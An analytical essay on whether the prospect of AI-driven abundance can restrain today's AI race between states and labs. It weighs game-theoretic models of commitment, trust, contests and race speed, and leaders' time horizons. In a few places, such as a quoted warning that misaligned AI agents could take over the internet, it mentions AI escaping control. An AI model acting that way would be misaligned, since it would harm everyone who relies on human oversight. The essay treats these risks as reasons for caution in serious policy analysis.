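# The timing gap between AI competition now and abundance later

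## The argument from abundance and the objection about timing

Many people who work on artificial intelligence expect it to make the world far richer. Some of them argue that if total resources are going to grow by a factor of hundreds or more, called abundance here, then governments and companies that now compete over AI would gain more by sharing the new wealth than by fighting over it. On this view, each rival should give up something that would help it win, such as speed, a weapon or a lead, in return for an expected share of the abundance.

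The timing objection is that the wealth comes too late to restrain competition over AI. That competition is already intense and may peak within a few years, while the largest gains may take much longer. The timing gap is the interval between the two. A government deciding this year whether to hold back a military AI programme has rivals now but does not yet have a thousandfold larger economy to share. If gains that arrive after the race cannot restrain the people racing, abundance may make the world pleasant afterwards without reducing the danger during the race.

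### Drexler's argument

Eric Drexler, a researcher at RAND Europe and formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the fullest case for sharing. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), a talk at an effective altruism conference in London, he asked what would happen to the reasons for conflict if humanity had a thousand times its present resources. An essay of the same name (2024) sets out the idea more carefully. The title plays on the economic term "Pareto improvement", a change that leaves someone better off and no one worse off.

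The wealth would come from AI speeding up the making of complex systems. In *The Platform*, another essay in the same series, Drexler divides this work into design, development, production, deployment and adaptation, and argues that AI can eventually accelerate all five. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, makes the related forecast that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of technological progress into years or months.

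Drexler's model has two actors, who each hold half of one unit of resources. While the total stays fixed, whatever one gains the other loses. He assumes log utility, so each doubling of resources is worth the same to an actor however rich it is. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. An actor's gain in utility is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of its final resources to its starting resources.

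Now let the total grow, and compare two plans. An actor can accept an even split, or it can try to grab 90% of everything. Drexler presents the comparison in charts. In numbers, with natural logarithms, it comes out like this:

| Total resources grow by a factor of | Gain from an even split | Gain from taking 90% | Gain of the rival left with 10% | A grab pays if its risk of failing is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
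| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 | 59% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.89 | 0.69 | 20% |
| 100 | 4.61 | 5.19 | 3.00 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 | 8% |

The last column assumes that a failed grab leaves the grabber where it started, with a gain of zero. After a thousandfold expansion, the even split is worth 6.91 for certain. A grab that fails with probability *p* is worth (1 − *p*) × 7.50 on average, so it beats the even split only if *p* is below about 8%. After a 50% expansion, by the same calculation, a grab is worthwhile even for an actor that expects to fail more often than not. A rival left with a tenth of the total has less than a third of what it started with after 50% growth, but two hundred times what it started with after thousandfold growth, so even the loser of an unequal division then has something to protect.

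Abundance weakens the incentive to grab by increasing the amount that a failed grabber loses. The gain from success stays the same, because under log utility going from half of the total to 90% of it is worth 0.59 at every scale. Drexler adds in a note that most people would care less about doubling a huge windfall than about doubling their present wealth, in which case the model understates the argument. The result depends heavily on the curvature of the utility function. An actor that valued every unit of resources equally would still grab after a thousandfold expansion at any risk of failure below about 44%, and more growth would barely lower that figure.

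The argument also depends heavily on what happens to an actor whose grab fails. Suppose the actor still gets 10% of the *expanded* total, because the economy grows whoever wins. Then a grab is worthwhile whenever its risk of failure is below 27%, whether the economy grows by 50% or a thousandfold, since growth multiplies every outcome equally. In this model, abundance gives an actor reason for restraint only to the extent that fighting might destroy the abundance or shut the actor out of it. Drexler has such cases in mind and mentions global destruction. That danger seems real in a war between nuclear powers, but it is much less clear in a commercial race or a quiet sprint to get ahead in military AI, where the loser might reasonably expect to live in a rich world anyway.

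### Four versions of the objection

The model contains no dates. The actors choose, the total grows and they divide it, in effect all at once. Drexler says explicitly that he means a single large decision and that a series of small ones would be different.

No single author seems to have stated the whole timing objection. The closest is one line in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by a sympathetic reader, which lists several topics that Drexler says little about, including which of AI's many effects will come first. Parts of the objection appear in separate literatures as four different complaints: disbelief, impatience, distrust and fear.

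The simplest is disbelief, since an actor that does not expect abundance will not give anything up for it. Drexler himself said in the 2018 talk that the technologies policymakers find credible and the ones that physics and engineering allow are "disjoint sets". Some informed people also doubt the speed. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, puts the restructuring of work and institutions around AI last and slowest in a sequence of four phases. The speaker thinks it takes decades and has not really begun even in software engineering. Such doubt greatly weakens Drexler's numerical argument. An actor that gives the thousandfold expansion one chance in ten, and otherwise expects no growth at all, should grab whenever the risk of failing is below 46%, while a believer should do so only when it is below 8%.

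An impatient actor can accept the forecast and still give it little weight, because each year of delay makes a payoff count for less in its decisions. Drexler acknowledges this in the talk by assuming a "decision time horizon that spans this large change", meaning that actors take account of consequences that far ahead when they decide. Nobody appears to have raised this objection to Drexler's argument at any length, which is odd, since one can check whether presidents and chief executives look that far ahead.

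A state may distrust a rival's promise to share the abundance. The most careful treatment of such distrust is *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One difficulty is that penalties that hold a state to its word today may not do so once AI has made it far stronger. After massive economic growth, sums that are very large now "might seem trivial by tomorrow's standards". Another is that intentions change, because new people take office and because power changes the people who have it. Patell and Guest are writing about a promise not to attack, but both difficulties also apply to a promise to share, especially the one about penalties. A forfeit worth 1% of an economy today would be worth a thousandth of 1% after a thousandfold expansion. The growth that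 makes the promise attractive also makes the penalty for breaking it small relative to the economy, which is an example of what political scientists call a commitment problem.

Patell and Guest do not think the situation is hopeless. An adversary that is unsure whether the United States will ever gain a decisive advantage needs less reassurance than one that is certain it will, and may need that reassurance only until it catches up.

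The remaining reason to race is fear. An actor that believes abundance is coming, is willing to wait for it and trusts its rival to share might still race, because it could lose its security or its existence before the gains arrive. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that advances in AI could rupture the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely, and they expect states to sabotage rival AI projects that threaten them. Patell and Guest discuss the extreme case, in which a government that foresees its own destruction risks nuclear war to avert that outcome. They also note that researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang among those who consider it most likely.

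An OpenAI paper on international security gives an example of how military change could come first. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which deter attack because they are hard to find. If AI produced a century of military science every decade, then before the last of them was first deployed, science would already be fifty years past the level planners expected at the end of that submarine's life. The paper does not predict when or whether such a pace will arrive, so the example is more a reason for worry than a forecast.

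Log utility makes a bigger share look unimportant, but it also makes ruin look terrible. An actor that falls to a thousandth of its present resources loses 6.91 units of utility, exactly as much as it would gain from an even split of a thousandfold expansion, and losing everything is infinitely bad. So an actor that reasons as Drexler's model supposes has a strong reason to keep racing if it sees a real chance of ruin from falling behind. Drexler accepts much of this. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of the series, he writes that radical abundance addresses motivation but "doesn't address security". For security, he looks to other uses of AI, namely defensive systems on a very large scale and ways for each side to verify what the other is doing.

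### Drexler's reply

Drexler responds to the objection about timing by arguing that the wealth does not have to exist yet. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* requires only that the prospects be "understood in advance". People often give things up for expected gains, and the practical question is how to get decision-makers to expect this wealth.

To deal with this, the 2018 talk proposes that experts outside government hold unofficial discussions, known as track two, and draft agreements that the American military, the Chinese Communist Party and other powerful groups could all accept. Official policy would continue unchanged in the meantime. Drexler expects "a hard shove" at some point, when AI visibly transforms production and weapons and the assumptions behind present policy collapse. Officials who ask what to do next would then have an alternative ready, and would know that their counterparts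 had also seen it.

Drexler made the sequence more definite in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), in which states continue to compete in the near term, prepare contingency plans and then pivot "late in the game". He sketches a scenario in which studies and unofficial talks prepare the ground until mounting uncertainty forces governments to reconsider. They then shift their forces quickly towards defence, under verification, producing a stable balance between powers that keep their autonomy. The shift might take years, or only months in fast scenarios. Drexler attributes the pivot less to wealth than to the fact that no competitor can be confident of winning an AI arms race. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that none of this needs a consensus today, because analysts can prepare options that their leaders have not asked for.

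This answers disbelief well, since events would supply the evidence that arguments could not. It also helps with impatience, because a leader who decides late has less time to wait. But the race continues until the pivot, so the prospect of abundance restrains nobody during most of the period that the objection is about. The pivot also has to fall in a narrow window, late enough for sceptics to believe and early enough that no one has won or expects to win. Drexler notes that a power that became confident of a decisive lead might provoke a preemptive strike.

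Everyone also has to see the rapid change, and there is some evidence that they may not. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, spent three months inside the AI company Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. If companies treat the clearest signs of rapid change as trade secrets, rival governments could reach very different views about how much time is left.

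Drexler returned to the incentives in *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), with illustrative payoffs for two great powers. If both cooperate, each gets 95. If one seeks domination while the other cooperates, the winner gets 100 and the loser −100. If both seek domination, each faces an uncertain result between those extremes. An all-or-nothing bid for dominance would beat a secure 95 only if the risk of losing were below 2.5%, which fits the earlier arithmetic. But seeking domination yields 100 rather than 95 if the other side cooperates, and avoids a certain −100 if the other side seeks domination too. Each side therefore does better by seeking domination whatever it expects the other to do, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

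Drexler thinks informed states with confidence in each other would cooperate. He proposes that a state which sees the opportunity should put pressure on one that does not, mainly by warning it where the race leads. The obstacles he names are ignorance of the options, institutional inertia and lack of trust. His argument depends mostly on the states' confidence in each other, because abundance only narrows the temptation to cheat to five points, and removing it would require the ability to detect cheating in time to respond. Drexler also concedes that figures based on material welfare may leave out "the joys of crushing an adversary".

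### How long the gap may be

None of the prominent forecasts from late 2026 gives a date for a thousandfold expansion, though they do date events along the way, such as the automation of AI research or of all work. At 3.5% a year, which Drexler gives as the typical rate of world growth, a thousandfold expansion takes about 200 years. At 30% a year it takes 26 years. If output doubled every year, far faster than any large economy has ever grown, it would take ten. At any of these rates, a tenfold expansion takes a third as long. By the table above, that is enough to lower the risk at which a grab stops being worthwhile to 20%, so the argument might gain some force well before full abundance.

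AI is advancing very fast. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the length of task a model can complete, in human working time, and METR tracks how quickly that length doubles. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, although the task lengths themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimates that research inside Anthropic is progressing at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

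In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) disputes what such trends imply for real work. Naam compares extrapolations of METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Naam also reports that the discrepancy is growing, so the dispute extends to how fast AI is progressing in practice.

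Forecasters who look at this evidence disagree widely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median of 2040 for full automation. When Patel hosted Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that outstrips human experts before 2029, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's timeline has also shortened since 2025, when Erdil defended a forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast that fully automating remote work alone would take about thirty more years.

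On the generous assumption that output doubles every year once these milestones arrive, a thousandfold expansion would come around 2040 by Patel's date and around 2050 by Erdil's. With growth of 30% a year, it would come in the mid-2050s or the mid-2060s. It would come later still if institutions take decades to adapt, as the AI as Normal Technology talk argues. Faster AI would not necessarily shorten the gap, because it would bring forward the most dangerous part of the competition as well as the wealth.

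Dates given by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, illustrate the timing gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He also argues for slowing down, because AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and because a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. On these dates, the cures would come four to nine and a half years after the danger, and they would be only an early part of abundance.

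## When a gain that comes later can change a choice made now

In Drexler's comparison, impatience alone is not a reason to race. Suppose two rivals have even chances in a race where the winner gets 90% of a thousandfold larger total and the loser gets 10%. With the same log utility as before, the race is worth 6.40 to each on average, and an even split is worth 6.91. If either outcome arrives in ten years and both rivals discount at 5% a year, the race is worth 3.93 today and the split 4.24. A less patient actor would value both less but still prefer the split.

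The timing objection works only if racing brings some benefit sooner. That might be revenue from selling models along the way, protection against a rival's weapons, or votes. A fairly small early benefit can be enough, because it has to outweigh only the 0.51 advantage of sharing over racing, not the whole 6.91. Suppose racing brings an immediate benefit equal to a 10% rise in present resources. At a discount rate of 5% a year, sharing is still better if abundance arrives within about 34 years. At 20% a year, abundance has to arrive within about nine years, and a leader who may soon lose office could discount even more steeply. A bigger expansion does not extend these deadlines, because it adds the same amount to the value of racing and of sharing.

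Impatience favours racing if racing brings abundance sooner. At a discount rate of 5% a year, racing is better than splitting the proceeds if it brings the thousandfold expansion about 19 months sooner. A tenfold expansion would have to come about five years sooner. The more an actor expects to gain, the more it loses with each year of waiting. This is a problem for the argument from abundance where restraint means slowing AI down, but less so where rivals only agree in advance how to divide the proceeds.

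### How far an actor has to trust the promise

The comparison so far treats the even split as certain, but an actor that holds back is relying on its rival's promise. If the rival breaks that promise, the actor may end up with 10% of the total, worth 5.30 after a thousandfold expansion. Holding back then beats racing only if the actor thinks the rival is more than 68% likely to keep the promise.

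This figure is the same for any size of expansion. Under log utility, an even gamble between 90% and 10% of the total is worth as much as 30% for certain. That is three times the 10% a betrayed actor gets, while a kept promise gives 50%, or five times the betrayed actor's share. The threshold is ln 3 / ln 5, or 0.68, which depends only on these two ratios. So the prospect of a world a thousand times richer does not, in itself, make a rival's promise easier to accept.

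Things change if racing might destroy the gains. Suppose that a race also carries a 10% risk of a disaster that returns both sides to their starting point. The trust that an actor needs before it holds back then depends on growth, and also on whether its own restraint is enough to remove the danger:

| Total resources grow by a factor of | Trust needed with no disaster risk | Trust needed if one side's restraint removes a 10% risk | Trust needed if the risk remains when the rival cheats |
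|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 68% | 69% | 66% |
| 10 | 68% | 57% | 59% |
| 100 | 68% | 43% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 29% | 46% |

After 50% growth, a disaster that forces a return to the starting point is slightly better than the average result of the race, so the threat of it does not encourage restraint. After thousandfold growth, the same disaster wipes out 6.40 units of expected gain. Abundance helps in this calculation because a disaster would destroy more. It helps much less if a rival that cheats keeps racing alone and the danger remains, which seems the more realistic case for an accident with AI.

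A bad enough disaster encourages restraint even without abundance. If the 10% risk were of a disaster that left both sides with a thousandth of their present resources, and one side's restraint removed that risk, the trust needed would be about 26% after only 50% growth. After thousandfold growth, an actor would hold back even if it were sure of betrayal. All these results assume log utility. If there were no disaster risk, an actor that valued every unit of resources equally would need complete trust. With the original 10% risk, it would still need about 88% trust after thousandfold growth.

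In two papers on competition between states, the case for restraint also depends on the risk of disaster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each either race towards superintelligence, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. They find that pausing is in a state's own interest once the harm from losing control is large enough relative to the benefit of a safe win. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less harm is needed to make pausing worthwhile. When the states are nearly level and a catastrophe would do less harm, both race even if they expect it to end badly.

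Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care most about survival. A race would then risk war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home. Even a small risk can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. With Drexler's payoffs from *Coercive Cooperation*, a state that expected the other to cooperate would do better to cooperate too if a bid for dominance had more than a 2.5% chance of losing. But each state would still race if it expected the other to, so it would need some assurance about what the other was doing.

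### Why a winner may not pay

Better communication and good intentions would reduce some kinds of distrust, but they do not solve the commitment problem, in which both sides can see that one of them will later have the power and the motive to break the deal.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight at all, since war destroys things that they could have divided. One of Fearon's answers concerns a state, A, whose power is about to grow. In each period A demands a share of whatever is in dispute, and its rival B either accepts or goes to war. A's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ now and will be *p*₂, a higher number, from the next period on. Once A is stronger it will demand as much as B would rather concede than fight over, and nothing A says today can prevent that. The most A can do is give B everything for one period. B attacks now if

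δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

where *c* is B's cost of war and δ is the weight that a state gives to the next period relative to this one. Both states know all of this, and neither has misread the other. B attacks because it dislikes the peace that it would have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion.

Patience makes an attack more likely here, because a higher δ raises the left side of the condition and lowers the right. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 90%, and war would do B damage equal to the value of everything in dispute for one period. B accepts peace if it gives the next period half the weight of this one, but attacks if it gives it 90% of the weight. So leaders with longer horizons would not necessarily make a race for AI safer.

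Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the same mechanism is behind several kinds of conflict, including wars over first-strike advantages. A state that is weak now and expects to be strong must offer its rival, which can still fight, enough to prevent a war. Once strong, the state will not accept less than it could take by force, so it can credibly promise the rival only the rest of any future total. The deal fails if power shifts between one period and the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total minus what each side could secure by fighting.

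For patient states, Powell's condition for preventive war simplifies to Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where *d* is the fraction of the total that fighting destroys and Δ is the coming rise in A's chance of winning. Bargaining breaks down when the shift exceeds about 11 percentage points if war destroys 10% of the total, or 25 points if it destroys 20%. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough. As in the trust calculation, abundance helps prevent war only if a fight would destroy it, because that would raise *d*.

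A promise to share AI wealth fits this pattern closely. The leading state offers its rivals a share of later gains if they hold back now. If its lead gives it a decisive advantage, it has little material reason to keep the promise, and its rivals can no longer force it to. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, argues that commitment problems like this contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence.

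Repeated dealings often keep rivals honest, because each can punish the other next time. Fearon points out that this fails if a rival that trusts wrongly may be eliminated, since it could not then punish the other. Transferring some of the power itself is more promising, and Fearon thinks it may weaken the commitment problem if states can do it reliably. A company might achieve a similar effect by giving a rival a stake in advance, such as shares in the company.

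Making concessions in small steps can also help. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which states bargain over territory that is a source of military strength, so each concession leads to further demands. The states never fight if small concessions cause only small changes in power. If one concession can cause a sudden jump in power, as when a state gives up a mountain pass, bargaining can break down. This gives some theoretical support to staged exchange, as long as no single stage is decisive. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it produced an extremely rapid leap in military capability, because rivals could otherwise keep up. Staged exchange therefore looks workable if AI advances fairly smoothly, and weakest if it advances suddenly, the scenario in which people most fear losing.

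### Whether a larger prize makes rivals fight harder

Abundance might even make competition worse, since there is more to win. In the standard economic model of a contest, each rival's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort. Corchón (2007), in *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, gives the effort that each of *n* equal contestants makes in equilibrium:

*G* = ε(*n* − 1)*V* / (*n*²*c*)

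Here *V* is the value of the prize, *c* is the cost of a unit of effort, and ε measures how strongly effort affects the chance of winning. Two rivals with ε equal to 1 each spend a quarter of the prize's value trying to win it. Ten such rivals together spend 90% of it. Effort rises in proportion to the value of the prize.

In that formula, contestants value every unit of the prize equally. In *Rent dissipation in share contests*, Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020) let the value of an extra unit fall as a contestant's share grows. They find that if this value falls steeply enough, effort becomes small relative to the prize when the prize is large. With log utility in their equation, the size of the prize cancels out, so rivals make the same effort for a prize a thousand times as large. With square-root utility, their effort would rise about 32-fold.

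So the assumption of log utility, which makes sharing attractive in Drexler's model, also stops abundance from intensifying the contest, but it does not make anyone try less hard. Log utility seems to describe a person, or perhaps a government, better than a company whose owners want as much money as they can get. The standard formula may fit such a company better, and a larger prize would then be a reason to race harder.

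### Giving the loser a stake

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the most direct model of sharing and one of the oldest models of an AI race. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0.

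The loser's stake enters through what the paper calls enmity, *e*. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *e*. With enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and with enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about capability. If none of them knows even its own, and the most capable team possible would have a capability of μ, the probability of disaster with *n* teams is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. For two teams with μ equal to 1, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

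| Value to the loser of a rival's success (own success = 100%) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 50% | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 75% | 0% | 47% | 23% |

A larger stake for the loser makes the race safer in all three cases, because a team that would do fairly well by losing has less reason to skimp on safety. Abundance can also reduce enmity without any deal. If the division is again 90/10 and a disaster puts both sides back where they started, then under log utility the loser's result is worth 24% as much as the winner's after a tenfold expansion and 71% as much after a thousandfold one. When both teams' capabilities are known, moving from the smaller expansion to the larger lowers the probability of disaster from 57% to 26%.

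This is probably the best formal argument that abundance could restrain a race still under way. But the model leaves out timing. Both teams believe in the stake when they choose their safety levels, and the winner always honors it. A promise that the loser doubts, or discounts heavily relative to an earlier payoff, would reduce enmity by less.

### What drives the speed of a race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, does include dates. Three equal AI labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest. Gan studies the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Half of the industry's final value goes to commercial leadership as a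 prize, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by 2.5. The labs discount future value at 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year.

Racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that sets the same share for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the probability to 6%. Discounting over the extra 51 months reduces the final value by about 12%, but the labs' chance of surviving to receive it rises from 25% to 94%.

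Gan works out why racing labs turn down such a good trade by asking how much safer a month of delay would have to make the industry before a lab accepted it. The answer is a cut of 8.3% a month in cumulative hazard, which is the risk of catastrophe added up over the period. That figure has three parts:

- 0.25 points come from discounting.
- 0.50 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.
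- 7.5 points come from the contest, since a month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning the prize.

Under the common rule only the discounting remains, because the labs all arrive together and no delay changes who wins.

The contest therefore matters about thirty times as much as discounting, but Gan did not measure this in real companies. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose to race at that speed. The result is better read as showing that ordinary impatience cannot explain such a fast race. With a 25% probability of catastrophe instead, the required cut is only 1.7% a month. Gan also estimates that the contest accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule in the main case, and 44% in the safer one. These shares are averages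 over the two orders in which the causes can be removed.

In this model, labs slow down when less of the final value depends on winning. If the prize for winning falls from half of that value to a quarter, and nothing else changes, labs cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to about 8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Making everyone richer would not slow the labs down. If the prize and the rest of each lab's value both grew a thousandfold, every lab would choose exactly as before, because its decision depends only on the proportion between them. For a new division of the value to slow the labs, they have to believe in it when they choose their speed.

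One lab acting alone achieves far less than a common rule. If it slows to the pace that rule would set, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. Voluntary safety commitments that don't limit speed, like those in the White House Accord that AI companies signed in September 2026, do not slow the race in Gan's model. If labs published every research finding immediately, the race would slow to the coordinated pace, because no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read the results too.

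Another recent model gives more reason to hope that one company's example can influence others. According to a summary from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn find that rivals should slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach. They also find that firms may keep racing even when the expected value of reaching human-level AI is negative, because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

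### Where patience matters

In Gan's model, labs choose a speed once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment and can see each other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety, and the danger does not fall as that gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm earns continuous profits that rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Racing therefore raises a firm's profits from the first day, as the timing objection requires.

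The result depends on the *effective hazard*, which is the constant level of danger that would make racing forever, starting level with safety, worth the same as it is under the actual, changing danger. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety as a fraction of top speed. Pacing means that the leader may stop to let safety and its rival catch up, after which both firms advance no faster than safety does. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and there is no equilibrium of the kind studied in which they stay level with safety for good. If it is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing at all times is not.

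One of the paper's examples has α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so both outcomes are possible, and both firms would be better off pacing. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing at once, so it has reason to slow down only if it expects its rival to do the same.

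Pacing is also easier to sustain if firms can see what their rivals have. Fudenberg and Koh find that it becomes harder if new capabilities stay hidden until release, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before anyone reacts. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capabilities. In their model, teams choose only once, so they can use information to judge how close the race is but not to reward restraint. Real AI companies watch each other and adjust all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer model is the better guide on this point.

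In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lower discount rate favours pacing, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers it would meet later in the race. In their example, halving the discount rate from 3 per unit of time raises the effective hazard from 0.9 to about 1.26, and racing at all times is then no longer an equilibrium. Raising it from 3 to 10 instead lowers the effective hazard to about 0.33, and permanent pacing becomes impossible. If the danger is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety, patience has no effect on which outcomes are possible.

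In Gan's model, patience also favours going slower, but by much less and for a different reason. A patient lab loses less by waiting for its payoff. Even if labs did not discount at all, they would still require a 7.5% cut in hazard for each month of delay, compared with 8.3% now, because they would still lose ground in the contest by delaying. Longer horizons among the people in charge could therefore slow a race a lot if danger builds up and rivals respond to each other, but very little if a single prize goes mostly to whoever arrives early. By Fearon's condition, however, a longer horizon is a reason to strike sooner for a state that expects a rival to overtake it for good.

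## How far ahead political leaders look

A leader who may soon lose office has a reason to discount the future beyond ordinary impatience. Suppose a leader has a 25% chance of leaving office each year and cares only about results that arrive while still in power. The chance of lasting ten years is 0.75^10, or 5.6%, so a benefit ten years away gets about 6% of the weight of the same benefit now. This is equivalent to a discount rate of 33% a year. If the leader also discounts the future by 5% a year out of impatience, the combined rate is 40% and the weight falls to about 3%.

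Most leaders probably care about something beyond their own time in office, such as their reputation, party or country. The table uses the same leader, with both reasons for discounting, but varies how much weight the leader gives to results that arrive after leaving office. The last column uses the earlier example, in which racing brings an immediate benefit equal to a 10% rise in present resources, while sharing is worth more once abundance arrives.

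| Weight on results after leaving office (results in office = 100%) | Weight today of a payoff ten years away | Sharing beats racing if abundance arrives within about |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 5 years |
| 20% | 15% | 8 years |
| 50% | 32% | 20 years |
| 100% | 61% | 34 years |

A leader who cares half as much about the world after leaving office as about their time in office can wait four times as long as one who cares only about their time in office. Greater job security has a smaller effect, since halving the yearly chance of leaving extends the longest wait for the second leader from five years to about nine.

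A constant yearly risk of losing office describes a prime minister, who could be removed at any time, better than an American president. Donald Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the constitution bars a third. Xi Jinping faces no formal term limit but is 73. If AI matched the best experts in every field by 2030 and output then doubled every year, even a tenfold increase in output would take until about 2033. So if Trump gives any weight to abundance, it has to be because he cares about what happens after his presidency.

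### What voters reward

Leaders who want their party to stay in power have a reason to look as far ahead as voters will reward. Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested how far that is in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, using US federal spending on floods, hurricanes and other disasters. For the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, they compared the vote for the president's party in about 3,100 counties with disaster spending over the three years before each election. They accounted for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

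Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person increased the party's share of a county's vote by about 0.8 percentage points. They detected no electoral benefit from preparedness spending, although they estimated that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage. In line with these incentives, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

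Healy and Malhotra doubt that this is plain impatience. Relief paid out in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief spread over three years, and voters ignored even the preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Who got the money mattered more, since voters rewarded direct payments to individuals but not collective relief such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward preparedness that reached them personally. These tests also don't rule out impatience altogether, because a levee finished within one term may not hold back a flood until much later.

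A president who slowed AI down to prevent a disaster would be much like one who builds levees. The benefit is collective, and success means that nothing happens. A visible disaster can raise support for prevention for a while. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Californians approved $4.1 billion of bonds for flood control with 64% of the vote. In New Orleans in late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called flood protection their top concern, though that was a slightly narrower question. If a serious AI accident had the same effect, the support it created for restraint might last a year or two. That is another reason to think the window for Drexler's late pivot would be short.

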